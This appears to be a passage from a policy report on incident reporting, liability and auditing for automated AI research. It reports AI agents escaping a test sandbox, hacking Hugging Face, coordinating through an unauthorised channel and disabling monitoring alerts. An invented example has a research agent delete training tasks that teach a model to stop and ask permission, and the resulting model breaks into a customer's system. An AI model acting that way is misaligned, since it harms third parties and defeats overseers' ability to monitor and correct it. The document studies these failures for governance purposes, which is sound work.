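| EU Code of Practice | 25 July | 5 September | Possibly, if the model was on the EU market and the breach was serious |

OpenAI's public statement came before every deadline in the Hugging Face column. The Medicare notice would have been too late under any 72-hour rule and under the EU's five-day rule. It would have met California's deadline only if the developer had discovered the incident on 26 August or later.

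Even a report filed on time might not have reached Australia. California's agency may forward reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the statute doesn't mention foreign governments or victims. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", which is perhaps broad enough to include foreign governments. Where the harm occurs therefore affects who learns of it more than whether the developer must report it.

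The duty to report serious incidents in Article 55 of the AI Act sets no condition on where the harm occurs, so a developer would not obviously be right to argue that an intrusion in Australia is not a European incident. The Hugging Face case is difficult because an internal research model did most of the work. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part, and this gives the AI Office a better claim than it would have over the research model alone.

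### California's exception for tests

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running. The law probably did not require a report, but the exclusion is much narrower than the article reported. It applies only when a model deceives its developer in a test designed to elicit that deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking.

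The main obstacle is that nobody is known to have died or been hurt in the attack, and no published account puts the damage anywhere near the $1 billion that would make it a catastrophe. A prosecutor could still try to use the provision on deception, since the agents coordinated through an unauthorised channel and got around OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could answer that breaking through a barrier isn't the same as deceiving the people who built it. SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques", so a court would have to decide.

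A later discovery fits that provision better. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents used deception to do this during ordinary work, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report it within 15 days, even if no one was hurt. An agent that does research unsupervised could meet the same conditions.

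On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, but no claim that OpenAI failed to report the incident. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

### Slow detection

The delay between an event and the report is

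$$D = L + W,$$

where $L$ is the time the developer takes to notice the event and $W$ is the time the law then allows. In the Hugging Face case, $L$ was about eight days from the start of the attack. In the Medicare case it was between 44 and 74 days. Cutting California's 15 days to 72 hours would reduce $W$ by 12 days, but it would do nothing about the six weeks or more before discovery.

When the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company can benefit from not looking for incidents. Suppose that an agent at each of the invented companies, Alder and Birch, breaks into another firm on 1 March, and that each company must report within 72 hours of noticing. Alder watches its agents closely, notices on 2 March, and must report by 5 March. Birch rarely reads its logs, notices on 1 June, and has until 4 June. If it never noticed, it would never have to report. Both companies obey the law,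 although Birch's agent may have spent three months helping to build its successor.

If the reporting deadline ran from the event, Birch could be in breach before it knew anything was wrong. A company that discovered an old incident would then have a strong reason to keep quiet, because reporting it would also mean admitting that the report was late.

The law could instead start the clock when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident. The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info* quotes OpenAI's technical report as finding that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. On that basis, a 72-hour clock would have run out by about 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But a court might find it unfair to judge the company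 by monitoring it introduced only after the test.

A separate duty to monitor would avoid the argument about hindsight. A regulator could require developers to record every connection that a research agent makes outside its permitted environment, send alerts to someone who can stop the agent, and review the alerts within a day. Breaking this duty would be an offence even if no incident followed, so Birch would gain nothing by leaving its logs unread. SB 53 lets each large developer set its own monitoring standard in its framework.

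Monitoring will miss some things. If agents can switch off alerts, their developer needs a record that the agents can't access. California's complaint also cites OpenAI research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A monitoring standard would therefore need regular revision, but that is a weak argument against having one.

A much smaller change would be to add a line to the report form for the date the incident was discovered, which would help straight away and cost almost nothing. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act require a report to include the date of the incident but not the date of its discovery. Without the second date, an official can't tell from the required details whether the report is on time or how long the developer took to notice the incident.

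### Near misses

The Hugging Face attack was one of several incidents. According to KQED, OpenAI had disclosed a day before its announcement that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. California's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

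Most of these events probably fall outside SB 53, assuming that nobody was injured and no model deceived its developer in the way the statute describes. But a regulator told in April that agents were leaving their test environments could have asked every frontier developer to check for the same problem before July. Near misses are useful because they are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes. They matter more when models change quickly, since a developer may have only a few months to learn from one model's failure before starting to use the next.

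Legislators had earlier written broader definitions of a safety incident, but neither of the two below is now law. California's vetoed 2024 bill, described in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 took the same approach. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the qualifying events, which included a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The Hugging Face attack appears to fit both. New York later amended the act and replaced this definition with the narrower one in California's current law.

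A company that runs thousands of agents may see one of them attempt something forbidden every few minutes, and its safeguards will block nearly all of these attempts. If companies had to report every attempt, the regulator would soon stop reading the reports. It would be better to require reports only when an agent gets past a control, by reaching a system outside its permitted environment or by disabling its monitoring. Developers could report the serious cases within 72 hours and list the rest once a month.

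The attorney general's figure gives a rough idea of how much work reporting would take. If each of 80 reports took an employee a full day, together they would take about a third of one person's working year. For a company of OpenAI's size, that workload should easily pass the proportionality test, even if the true number of incidents is several times higher.

New York's regulator might be able to try this without a new statute, because *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, as published by Public.Law, lets it consider additional reporting requirements. A developer might object that the regulator would be restoring a definition the legislature had just removed. The federal bill would prevent this if it passed, because it bars states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It would replace California's weaker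 definition with a stronger federal one, but it would also stop New York from experimenting with new requirements.

### Confidential channels

A developer may hesitate to report a near miss if a plaintiff could use the report in a lawsuit. American aviation partly addresses this problem by letting pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which is not their regulator. A prompt report can protect a pilot from a penalty for an unintentional violation. A similar arrangement for AI would probably produce more reports, but it would have to exclude deliberate or reckless conduct. Otherwise, companies could use it to escape the consequences of poor containment.

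Confidentiality also keeps attackers from finding out about unrepaired weaknesses, but it stops other developers from learning from the report. The regulator could send those developers a short warning that leaves out the company's name and the technical details, though in a very small industry they may guess the name anyway.

Employees can report incidents that their company hasn't noticed or doesn't want to report. Anyone may submit a report to California's Office of Emergency Services, but under the definitions FindLaw reproduces, SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer might not qualify, although she could be the first to notice strange traffic. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the act doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation, and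 that it is unclear what a report will lead to.

### Reports so far

The public doesn't know how many incidents, if any, developers have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may leave out what companies call trade secrets. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about Hugging Face, but that doesn't establish that it filed a report under the act.

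California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries from 1 January 2027, and the state's register of agency reports shows none filed yet. Illinois developers must begin reporting incidents on the same day, according to Carahsoft. New York's first summary is due in 2028, and the first federal summary would be due that year too if the FRONTIER Act passed.

California's summary will contain only anonymised totals. A low total could mean that developers contain their models well, but it could equally mean that they detect few incidents or that their incidents hurt nobody. The office could make the total more informative by also publishing the median time between an incident and its discovery, which would not identify any company once there were enough reports. It would first have to ask developers when they discovered each incident.

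## Assigning responsibility to people and companies

An incident report can tell a regulator what happened without showing who should be held responsible. When engineers wrote all the training code, an investigator could find the person who made a change and ask why. If an AI agent chose the experiment, wrote the code and interpreted the result, there may be no such person. An engineer might have approved a change she had no time to read, her manager might have set a target for model quality, and the directors might have approved a budget, without any of them deciding to put a flaw in the next model.

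### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), long before AI agents did research. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which requires them to know how it will behave and to be able to change that.
2. A machine that learns from experience follows rules that its makers did not write and often cannot read.
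3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot predict some of its behaviour, even in principle.
4. So nobody has enough control over that behaviour to be responsible for it.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover some of the harm they cause. Automated AI research widens this gap because one learning machine helps to build another, which puts people a step further from the harm.

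The main objection to step 1 is that a company can foresee the kind of harm a research agent might cause without foreseeing the particular error. The keeper of a tiger can't predict when it will bite, but she knows that tigers bite, and courts make her pay because she chose to keep one. A company that sets up a research agent, decides how much freedom to give it and profits from its work is in much the same position.

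This reply works well for compensation but less well for blame. A court can order a company to pay without finding that anyone behaved badly, but sending someone to prison usually requires proof of a guilty state of mind. So even if every victim can sue someone, Matthias may be right that nobody is to blame for some harms.

The rule that employers pay for their employees' carelessness doesn't quite fit AI agents. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person, so it is unclear how an agent could break the law at all. If the agent has done no legal wrong, the company using it isn't liable under that rule. But according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever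 uses it. A company therefore can't disown its agent as a disobedient employee, though a victim may still have to prove that the company itself was careless.

### Named officers and boards

The simplest way to keep responsibility with people is to require each company to name a senior officer who answers for its AI research. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe their internal governance, and its civil penalties apply to the company. The attorney general therefore can't use the act to fine a company's head of research, whatever the company's framework says about her role.

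The EU Code of Practice is more specific. Signatories must divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles.

| Role | Task | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks from the company's models | Executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research |
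| Support and monitoring | Help with that work and check it | An executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit or someone similar |

The separation between ownership and monitoring is useful for governing RSI. A head of research who could double the pace of work by letting agents approve each other's changes has a strong incentive to believe this is safe. Under the Code, an executive who doesn't run the research must also look at the decision. Signatories must give the people in all four roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

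But the Code is voluntary, and the roles it assigns don't create personal liability. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider but not its chief risk officer. Executives can also delegate their share of the work, and the person who ends up doing it may again be an engineer several levels down with a long queue of changes to approve.

Delaware company law, which governs many large American companies, already requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to major risks, and not to ignore its warnings. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. Oversight of automated research seems about as central to a frontier developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker,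 so a board that never asked about it would be taking a legal risk.

The duty is weak in practice, however. Shareholders rarely win such cases, and any damages go to the company, not the people it harmed. A board that received a short quarterly report on automated research and asked a few questions would probably avoid liability. The board committee in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 might make such questions more regular.

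A board also needs the power to refuse. According to thezvi's account of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose special shares carry no right to profits, elects directors who will form a majority of the board. But the founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and together with employees they can overrule the trust. He also reads the prospectus as presenting recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Directors who wanted to slow that work would be opposing both the plan the company gave investors and the people who control most of the votes.

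### Employees who report danger

An officer's own staff are the people most likely to know that she approves changes without understanding them. SB 53 protects certain employees, mainly those who work on critical safety risks, when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports and normally share those reports with officers and directors every quarter, which makes it harder for a director to claim that nobody warned the board.

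The European rules protect more people. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and signatories to the Code promise not to retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no equivalent whistleblower protections. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The omission is odd because an earlier discussion draft from the same two lead sponsors included protections. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office presented that draft as a way to turn the leading state rules against retaliation into national standards. If the bill's limits on state law also displaced California's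 protections, employees would be worse off than they are now.

The gap matters more as research becomes automated. If Alder, the invented market leader, replaces 300 researchers with 30 people who supervise agents, it will have a tenth as many potential witnesses, and each will see less of the detail. The agents won't replace the lost witnesses. The National Law Review notes that no agent alerted a researcher in the Hugging Face attack.

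### Civil liability

Officers, boards and whistleblowers help prevent harm, but they do not compensate victims. Civil liability can, and *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) argues that it also gives companies a financial reason to find risks before release. The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. However, there are few precedents on who pays for harm caused by a rogue agent.

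Victims can already try several kinds of claim. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, writes that victims claiming negligence must generally show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused a legally recognised injury. Those claiming product liability must show that the AI system is a product and that it was defective or lacked adequate warnings. Dickinson Wright reports that a federal court in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward in 2025, but this was an early ruling, not a final judgment.

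Hacking laws fit AI agents less well. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets someone who loses at least $5,000 sue over intentional access without authorisation. If an agent breaks into a computer to finish its task, its developer may not have intended or even known about the break-in. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, is testing California's version of the law against OpenAI. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, mainly over how the company designs and markets its products.

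Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to address the problem of intent. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two standards. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to add reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Including "reason to know" removes the advantage a developer might gain by not testing its agent. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop the conduct.

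Rep. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which she presented as a draft on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) groups it with the Senate bill as a way to hold developers and operators liable for hacking. Neither proposal is law, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress while Trump remains president, so Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

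A broader proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability law to AI systems. Injured people and attorneys general could sue a developer for defective design or failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. This would also help a patient harmed by a flawed model's bad medical advice, even though no hacking was involved.

All these claims require evidence, which is mostly inside the company. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see" and proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm, so that they would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The difficulty of proof also weakens the incentive to be careful. If a precaution costs $c$ and reduces the probability of a harm $H$ by $\Delta p$, it is worth taking when $c < \Delta p \, H$. But if victims succeed in only a fraction $q$ of cases, a company that cares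 only about money will take it when

$$c < q \, \Delta p \, H.$$

Suppose a $1 million review of training changes would cut the probability of $200 million in harm from 2% to 1%. The review would prevent an average of $2 million in harm, so it is worth doing. But if victims win only one case in four, it would save the company an average of $500,000, which is less than the review costs. Strict liability would help victims win more often, though they would still have to show that the model caused the harm.

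Under any liability rule, a company can pay only what it has, so a company worth $5 billion has little more to fear from a $500 billion claim than from a $50 billion one. The panel that Keith covered discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident. Insurers might also insist on inspections, but they would struggle to price cover for a kind of accident that has never happened.

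### The model from finance

Financial firms have used automated systems to make fast decisions for decades, and regulators have not let them blame the software. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review propose the same approach for highly autonomous AI. American broker-dealers must name the individuals who supervise their staff and automated systems. An AI company could likewise name a senior person for each such system, with the authority to pause it, enough understanding to know when, and written procedures for referring problems to people. The duties would increase with autonomy, so a model that drafts emails would need little supervision and one that modifies its own code would need a lot.

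In 2012 a technician at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, forgot to install new code on one of the firm's eight servers. Old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls and also criticised the annual certification that its chief executive had to sign. The regulator only had to show that the firm lacked proper safeguards, not that anyone had intended the orders.

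Britain makes individuals answer for defined areas of a bank's business. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators must approve the appointment. Regulators can fine a manager if the bank breaks a rule in the manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018, a failed computer migration locked many customers of the bank TSB out of their accounts. A regulator later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure the supplier was ready, although he had not written the faulty software himself.

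That idea carries over well to automated AI research. A head of research can't read thousands of changes a day, but she can find out how many of them people review, whether anyone tests the reviewers with planted errors, and who can stop a run. A "reasonable steps" standard also suits a fast-moving technology, because what counts as reasonable can change without a new statute.

Other parts of the model carry over badly:

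- Knight's losses appeared within minutes. A flaw in training may appear a year later in another company's product, after the responsible officer has left.
- A trading firm can set a hard limit on the size or number of orders. Nobody knows how to set a similar limit on how far a change may alter a future model's behaviour.
- Financial regulators have long records of what good supervision looks like and large staffs to inspect it, while AI regulators are only starting.

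The delay is the easiest of these to deal with. A law could keep officers answerable for their decisions for several years after they leave office, and require the company to keep records that show whether they took reasonable steps.

### From a training change to a lawsuit

This invented case uses California and EU law as it stood in November 2026. Alder, an AI developer that has signed the EU Code, lets a research agent edit the code that trains its next model, to increase the share of long tasks the model completes. The agent finds that the model loses points on 2,000 practice tasks in which the right response is to stop and ask for permission. It classifies these tasks as faulty data and deletes them.

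An engineer approves this change and 39 others in ten minutes, an average of 15 seconds each. Alder's safety tests don't check whether the model stops when it lacks permission, so the model passes and Alder releases it. A delivery company in California then uses it to match invoices. When the model can't get into a customer's system, it finds an exposed password, breaks in and overwrites appointment records. The customer, a chain of dental clinics, closes for three days and loses $200,000, but nobody is hurt.

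| Step | Who owed which duty | Possible consequence today |
|---|---|---|
| Alder gives the agent access | Alder must follow its framework, and under the Code an executive must own the risk | A fine for Alder if it broke its own rules |
| The agent deletes the tasks | The agent has no legal duties | None for the agent |
| The engineer approves the change | She owes her employer careful work, and Alder must carry out any review it promised | Discipline for her, and a fine for Alder if it had promised a real review |
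| Alder tests and releases the model | Alder must take reasonable care and describe its risk assessments truthfully | A negligence or product claim, and a fine if its statements were false |
| The delivery company uses the model | It must take reasonable care over what the model can do and reach | A negligence claim by the clinics |

The clinics would probably find it easier to sue the delivery company, because it ran the agent. The company would want Alder to reimburse it, but its contract with Alder may prevent this. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The clinics never signed such a contract, so they can still sue Alder.

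The 15-second review would be good evidence that Alder was careless, but causation would be much harder to prove. Alder could argue that the model would have used the password anyway. The surest way to test this would be to repeat that part of the training with the 2,000 tasks restored and compare the two models. The clinics can't afford that, and they would first have to learn that the tasks had existed. If Alder kept no log of the deletion, their claim might fail for lack of evidence.

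Even with perfect logs, the clinics might have to persuade a judge that overwriting records damages property, because American courts often refuse negligence and product claims for purely financial losses. The hacking statutes don't require physical damage, but a claim under them could fail because neither company intended the break-in.

Whether California could fine Alder would depend on how precise Alder's framework was, since 15 seconds might pass as "appropriate" review of a routine data change. The break-in wouldn't count as a critical safety incident because it involved no injury or catastrophic risk. The engineer could in theory be liable for her own carelessness, but suing her would add little. An executive would generally be liable only for personally taking part in the wrong. The directors could be liable under Delaware's duty only if they had no working oversight system or ignored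 its warnings.

Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, the clinics would have to show that Alder had reason to know its model could hack and didn't add reasonable safeguards. It would no longer matter who deleted the practice tasks or whether anyone understood the change, so the responsibility gap would mostly disappear for this kind of harm. If the model had instead given a patient the wrong dose of a drug, the clinics would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

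### When a named person only absorbs blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had designed a job that required one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, which people do badly.

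An engineer who approves 40 changes in ten minutes has a similar job. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents often work too fast and produce too much for people to supervise them in detail. If the law made that engineer personally liable for every flaw, careful people would refuse the job, and the company could treat her approval as proof that it had supervised the agent.

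The objection is much weaker against the executive who decides how many changes each engineer must approve. She may not understand a particular change any better than the engineer, but she can hire more reviewers, narrow the agent's permissions or slow the work. Her duty should cover those decisions, and the law should judge her by the steps she took, not by whether a flaw got through. If the chief executive refuses her the staff or overrules her when she tries to stop a run, responsibility should move to him, and a written record of his decision would show when it did.

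A regulator could test whether the named officer's authority is real by asking for a list of every time she delayed, changed or stopped automated research. An officer who has approved 100,000 changes and refused none is probably not really supervising her agents, though they may be excellent.

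## Independent audits and embedded evaluators

Nearly everything regulators receive about automated research comes from the company's own files, including lists of an officer's refusals. In an independent audit, someone from outside the company checks that information. The audit's value depends on what the outsider has to find out, who hired them, and what happens if they find something wrong.

### What an outsider can check

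Suppose Alder, the fictional market leader, promises in its framework to test whether each new model can do AI research unsupervised. People use "auditing" for three quite different jobs an outsider could then do: checking whether Alder ran the test, whether the test is any good, or whether a particular model is safe to use.

| Question | What the outsider must see | What the outsider must know |
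|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its framework? | Test records, approvals and the staff involved | How to trace records and check internal controls |
| Is the framework good enough? | The risk analysis behind it, the safeguards and unpublished test results | How models could cause harm and which precautions work |
| Is this model safe? | The model itself, with and without its safeguards, for long enough to test it | How to bring out abilities that a model doesn't readily show |

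An experienced accountant could establish whether Alder ran its test, but she probably couldn't help much in determining whether the model did badly on purpose.

Access is often the hardest part to arrange. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, describes how outsiders can support its members' assessments of capabilities and safeguards "where appropriate". The EU Code of Practice calls for evaluators to have appropriate access but doesn't define what that means. Outside testers often get a restricted version of the model and little time to test it.

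### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who chooses and pays | What the outsider may see | Who hears the result | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer | Material that includes unredacted documents | The developer, then the state and the public | The attorney general may seek a fine |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Whatever the developer agrees to show | The developer | Nothing automatic |
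| FRONTIER Act, large developers | The developer | Records, staff and systems | The developer, then officials and the public | The government may seek a fine |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The developer, from a list of licensed organisations | Records, staff and systems, with narrower limits | The government and the developer at the same time, then the public | The developer must respond within 14 days |
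| Embedded evaluators | The developer chooses, and payment varies | Roughly what an employee sees | Whoever the agreement allows | Whatever the developer decides |

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require an outside audit. Each year, large developers must hire an auditor to check whether they follow their frameworks. According to Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The developer also sends the report to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, as Latham & Watkins note, so the auditor cannot fine anyone or stop anything.

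This audit can check some things that readers of Anthropic's framework can't, such as whether staff follow the procedures and whether reviewers ever refuse a model. But a company with a weak framework can still pass the audit.

California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. Under the final text of the first (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency must set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations. These organisations may charge market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding, but it needn't report what it found at any company. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which sponsored the law, describes the framework as voluntary.

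An earlier draft of the act gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for audits. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the signed act, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The change was sensible because companies could have looked for the most lenient certifier and used its certificate against victims, but it also removed much of the reason to buy an audit.

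The companion law regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws must register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't review their own work, or assign someone who worked on the same subject for the client in the past year. Their reports must describe any gaps in the access they had. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from joining the client for a year after the audit. The signed text only stops them from seeking a job there while they are working on the audit, so they could start negotiating as soon as that work ends.

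Licensed accountants count as meeting the law's independence and competence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. This seems reasonable for checking records but much less so for judging whether a model is dangerous. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects California's laws to lead to compulsory audits and 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

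### Verification under the FRONTIER Act

The yearly audit for large developers in the U.S. House of Representatives' text resembles the Illinois one, but it must also assess whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real power. That assessment could expose an officer who is there only to take the blame. The bill is inconsistent about what officials receive. One clause requires the developer to send them a redacted audit report, while another requires it to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

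To get a licence to assess very large developers, a verification organisation must submit its methods and show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, a stricter condition than independence from one client. A critical report then starts a fixed sequence:

1. The organisation sends the report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the organisation what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
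3. Within another seven days, the organisation gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion. It must also publish a redacted version of the report by then.

The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so the scheme's strength depends on rules that don't exist yet. The exception is an imminent catastrophic risk, which the organisation must refer to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order.

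### When the audited company pays

The auditor of a listed company has a well-known conflict of interest. It is supposed to protect investors, but the company pays its fee and can hire another auditor the next year. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron, an American energy company, and $27 million for other services to it. Enron, which had been hiding debts, collapsed in 2001, and Andersen's business collapsed the next year.

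Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A committee of independent directors, not the managers, now hires the auditor. The act also banned auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients, made lead partners rotate every five years, and created a public body to inspect auditors. The European Union later made listed companies change audit firms periodically. These reforms probably helped, but the client still pays the auditor. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion probably did not exist.

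The problem is likely to be worse in AI. Enron's $52 million was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, though it mattered far more to the office that handled the account. There are only a few leading AI developers, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, so each verification organisation will have few clients. An organisation with three clients paying equal fees would lose a third of its income if it offended one of them. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act forbid fees that depend on the result, but verification organisations would still want their contracts renewed.

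A more thorough remedy is to stop the company from choosing its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Rechecking would work less well in AI because catastrophic risk is much harder to measure than pollution.

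The FRONTIER Act could use the same approach if developers paid the fees into a fund and the Under Secretary assigned the organisations. This would cost developers almost nothing extra, so it should pass the proportionality test. But random assignment would have little effect with only two or three organisations, and each new one would need weeks to learn the company's systems. A fixed term of perhaps three years, which the developer could neither shorten nor renew, would limit how often this happened.

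### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its staff and data. Continuing access suits automated research better than a yearly visit because the evaluator can see changes as they happen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI made a similar commitment that month. Bodkin and colleagues describe the promised access as "employee-like" and add that Anthropic wants the government to require it.

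It is unclear how far either company has carried out its pledge. The closest example is METR's study of Anthropic, which had deep access and heavy redactions, but it began a month before the pledge and ended in October.

A pledge leaves the company free to choose the evaluator and end the arrangement. Their agreement also determines what the evaluator can tell outsiders. OpenAI says it has shared more about the confidentiality and publication terms for its outside testers, which is helpful, but a company can change its terms. A law could let the evaluator tell the regulator anything without the company's permission, and require the company to explain to the regulator why it dismissed an evaluator. Evaluators who work with the same company staff for years may also come to share their views. American bank regulators, who station examiners inside the largest banks, rotate them partly for this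 reason.

Regulators also need a way to specify how thorough an audit should be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels, which Bodkin and colleagues summarise. They run from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). From AAL-2 upwards, auditors have deep access for months, examine a company's safety, security and governance, and interview staff to learn how its procedures work in practice. METR's study was long enough for AAL-2, but it covered the pace of research more than the company's safety as a whole. Illinois could use such a scale to require a particular level of audit, so that a developer could not satisfy the law with a brief review of documents.

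### Do the staff still understand the research?

An auditor may find that a person approved every change without finding out whether that person understood any of them. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test understanding directly. These examine the people responsible for a piece of research, much as examiners question a student about a thesis, and the process has six stages:

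1. Outside experts join the company and learn how its systems and research work.
2. They follow code changes, experiments and plans, and watch for signs that people are reviewing less.
3. They select a piece of work, such as a new training method, either at random or because of those signs. They prepare questions before telling the people responsible.
4. At short notice, those people attend a meeting of up to about 90 minutes. They explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer.
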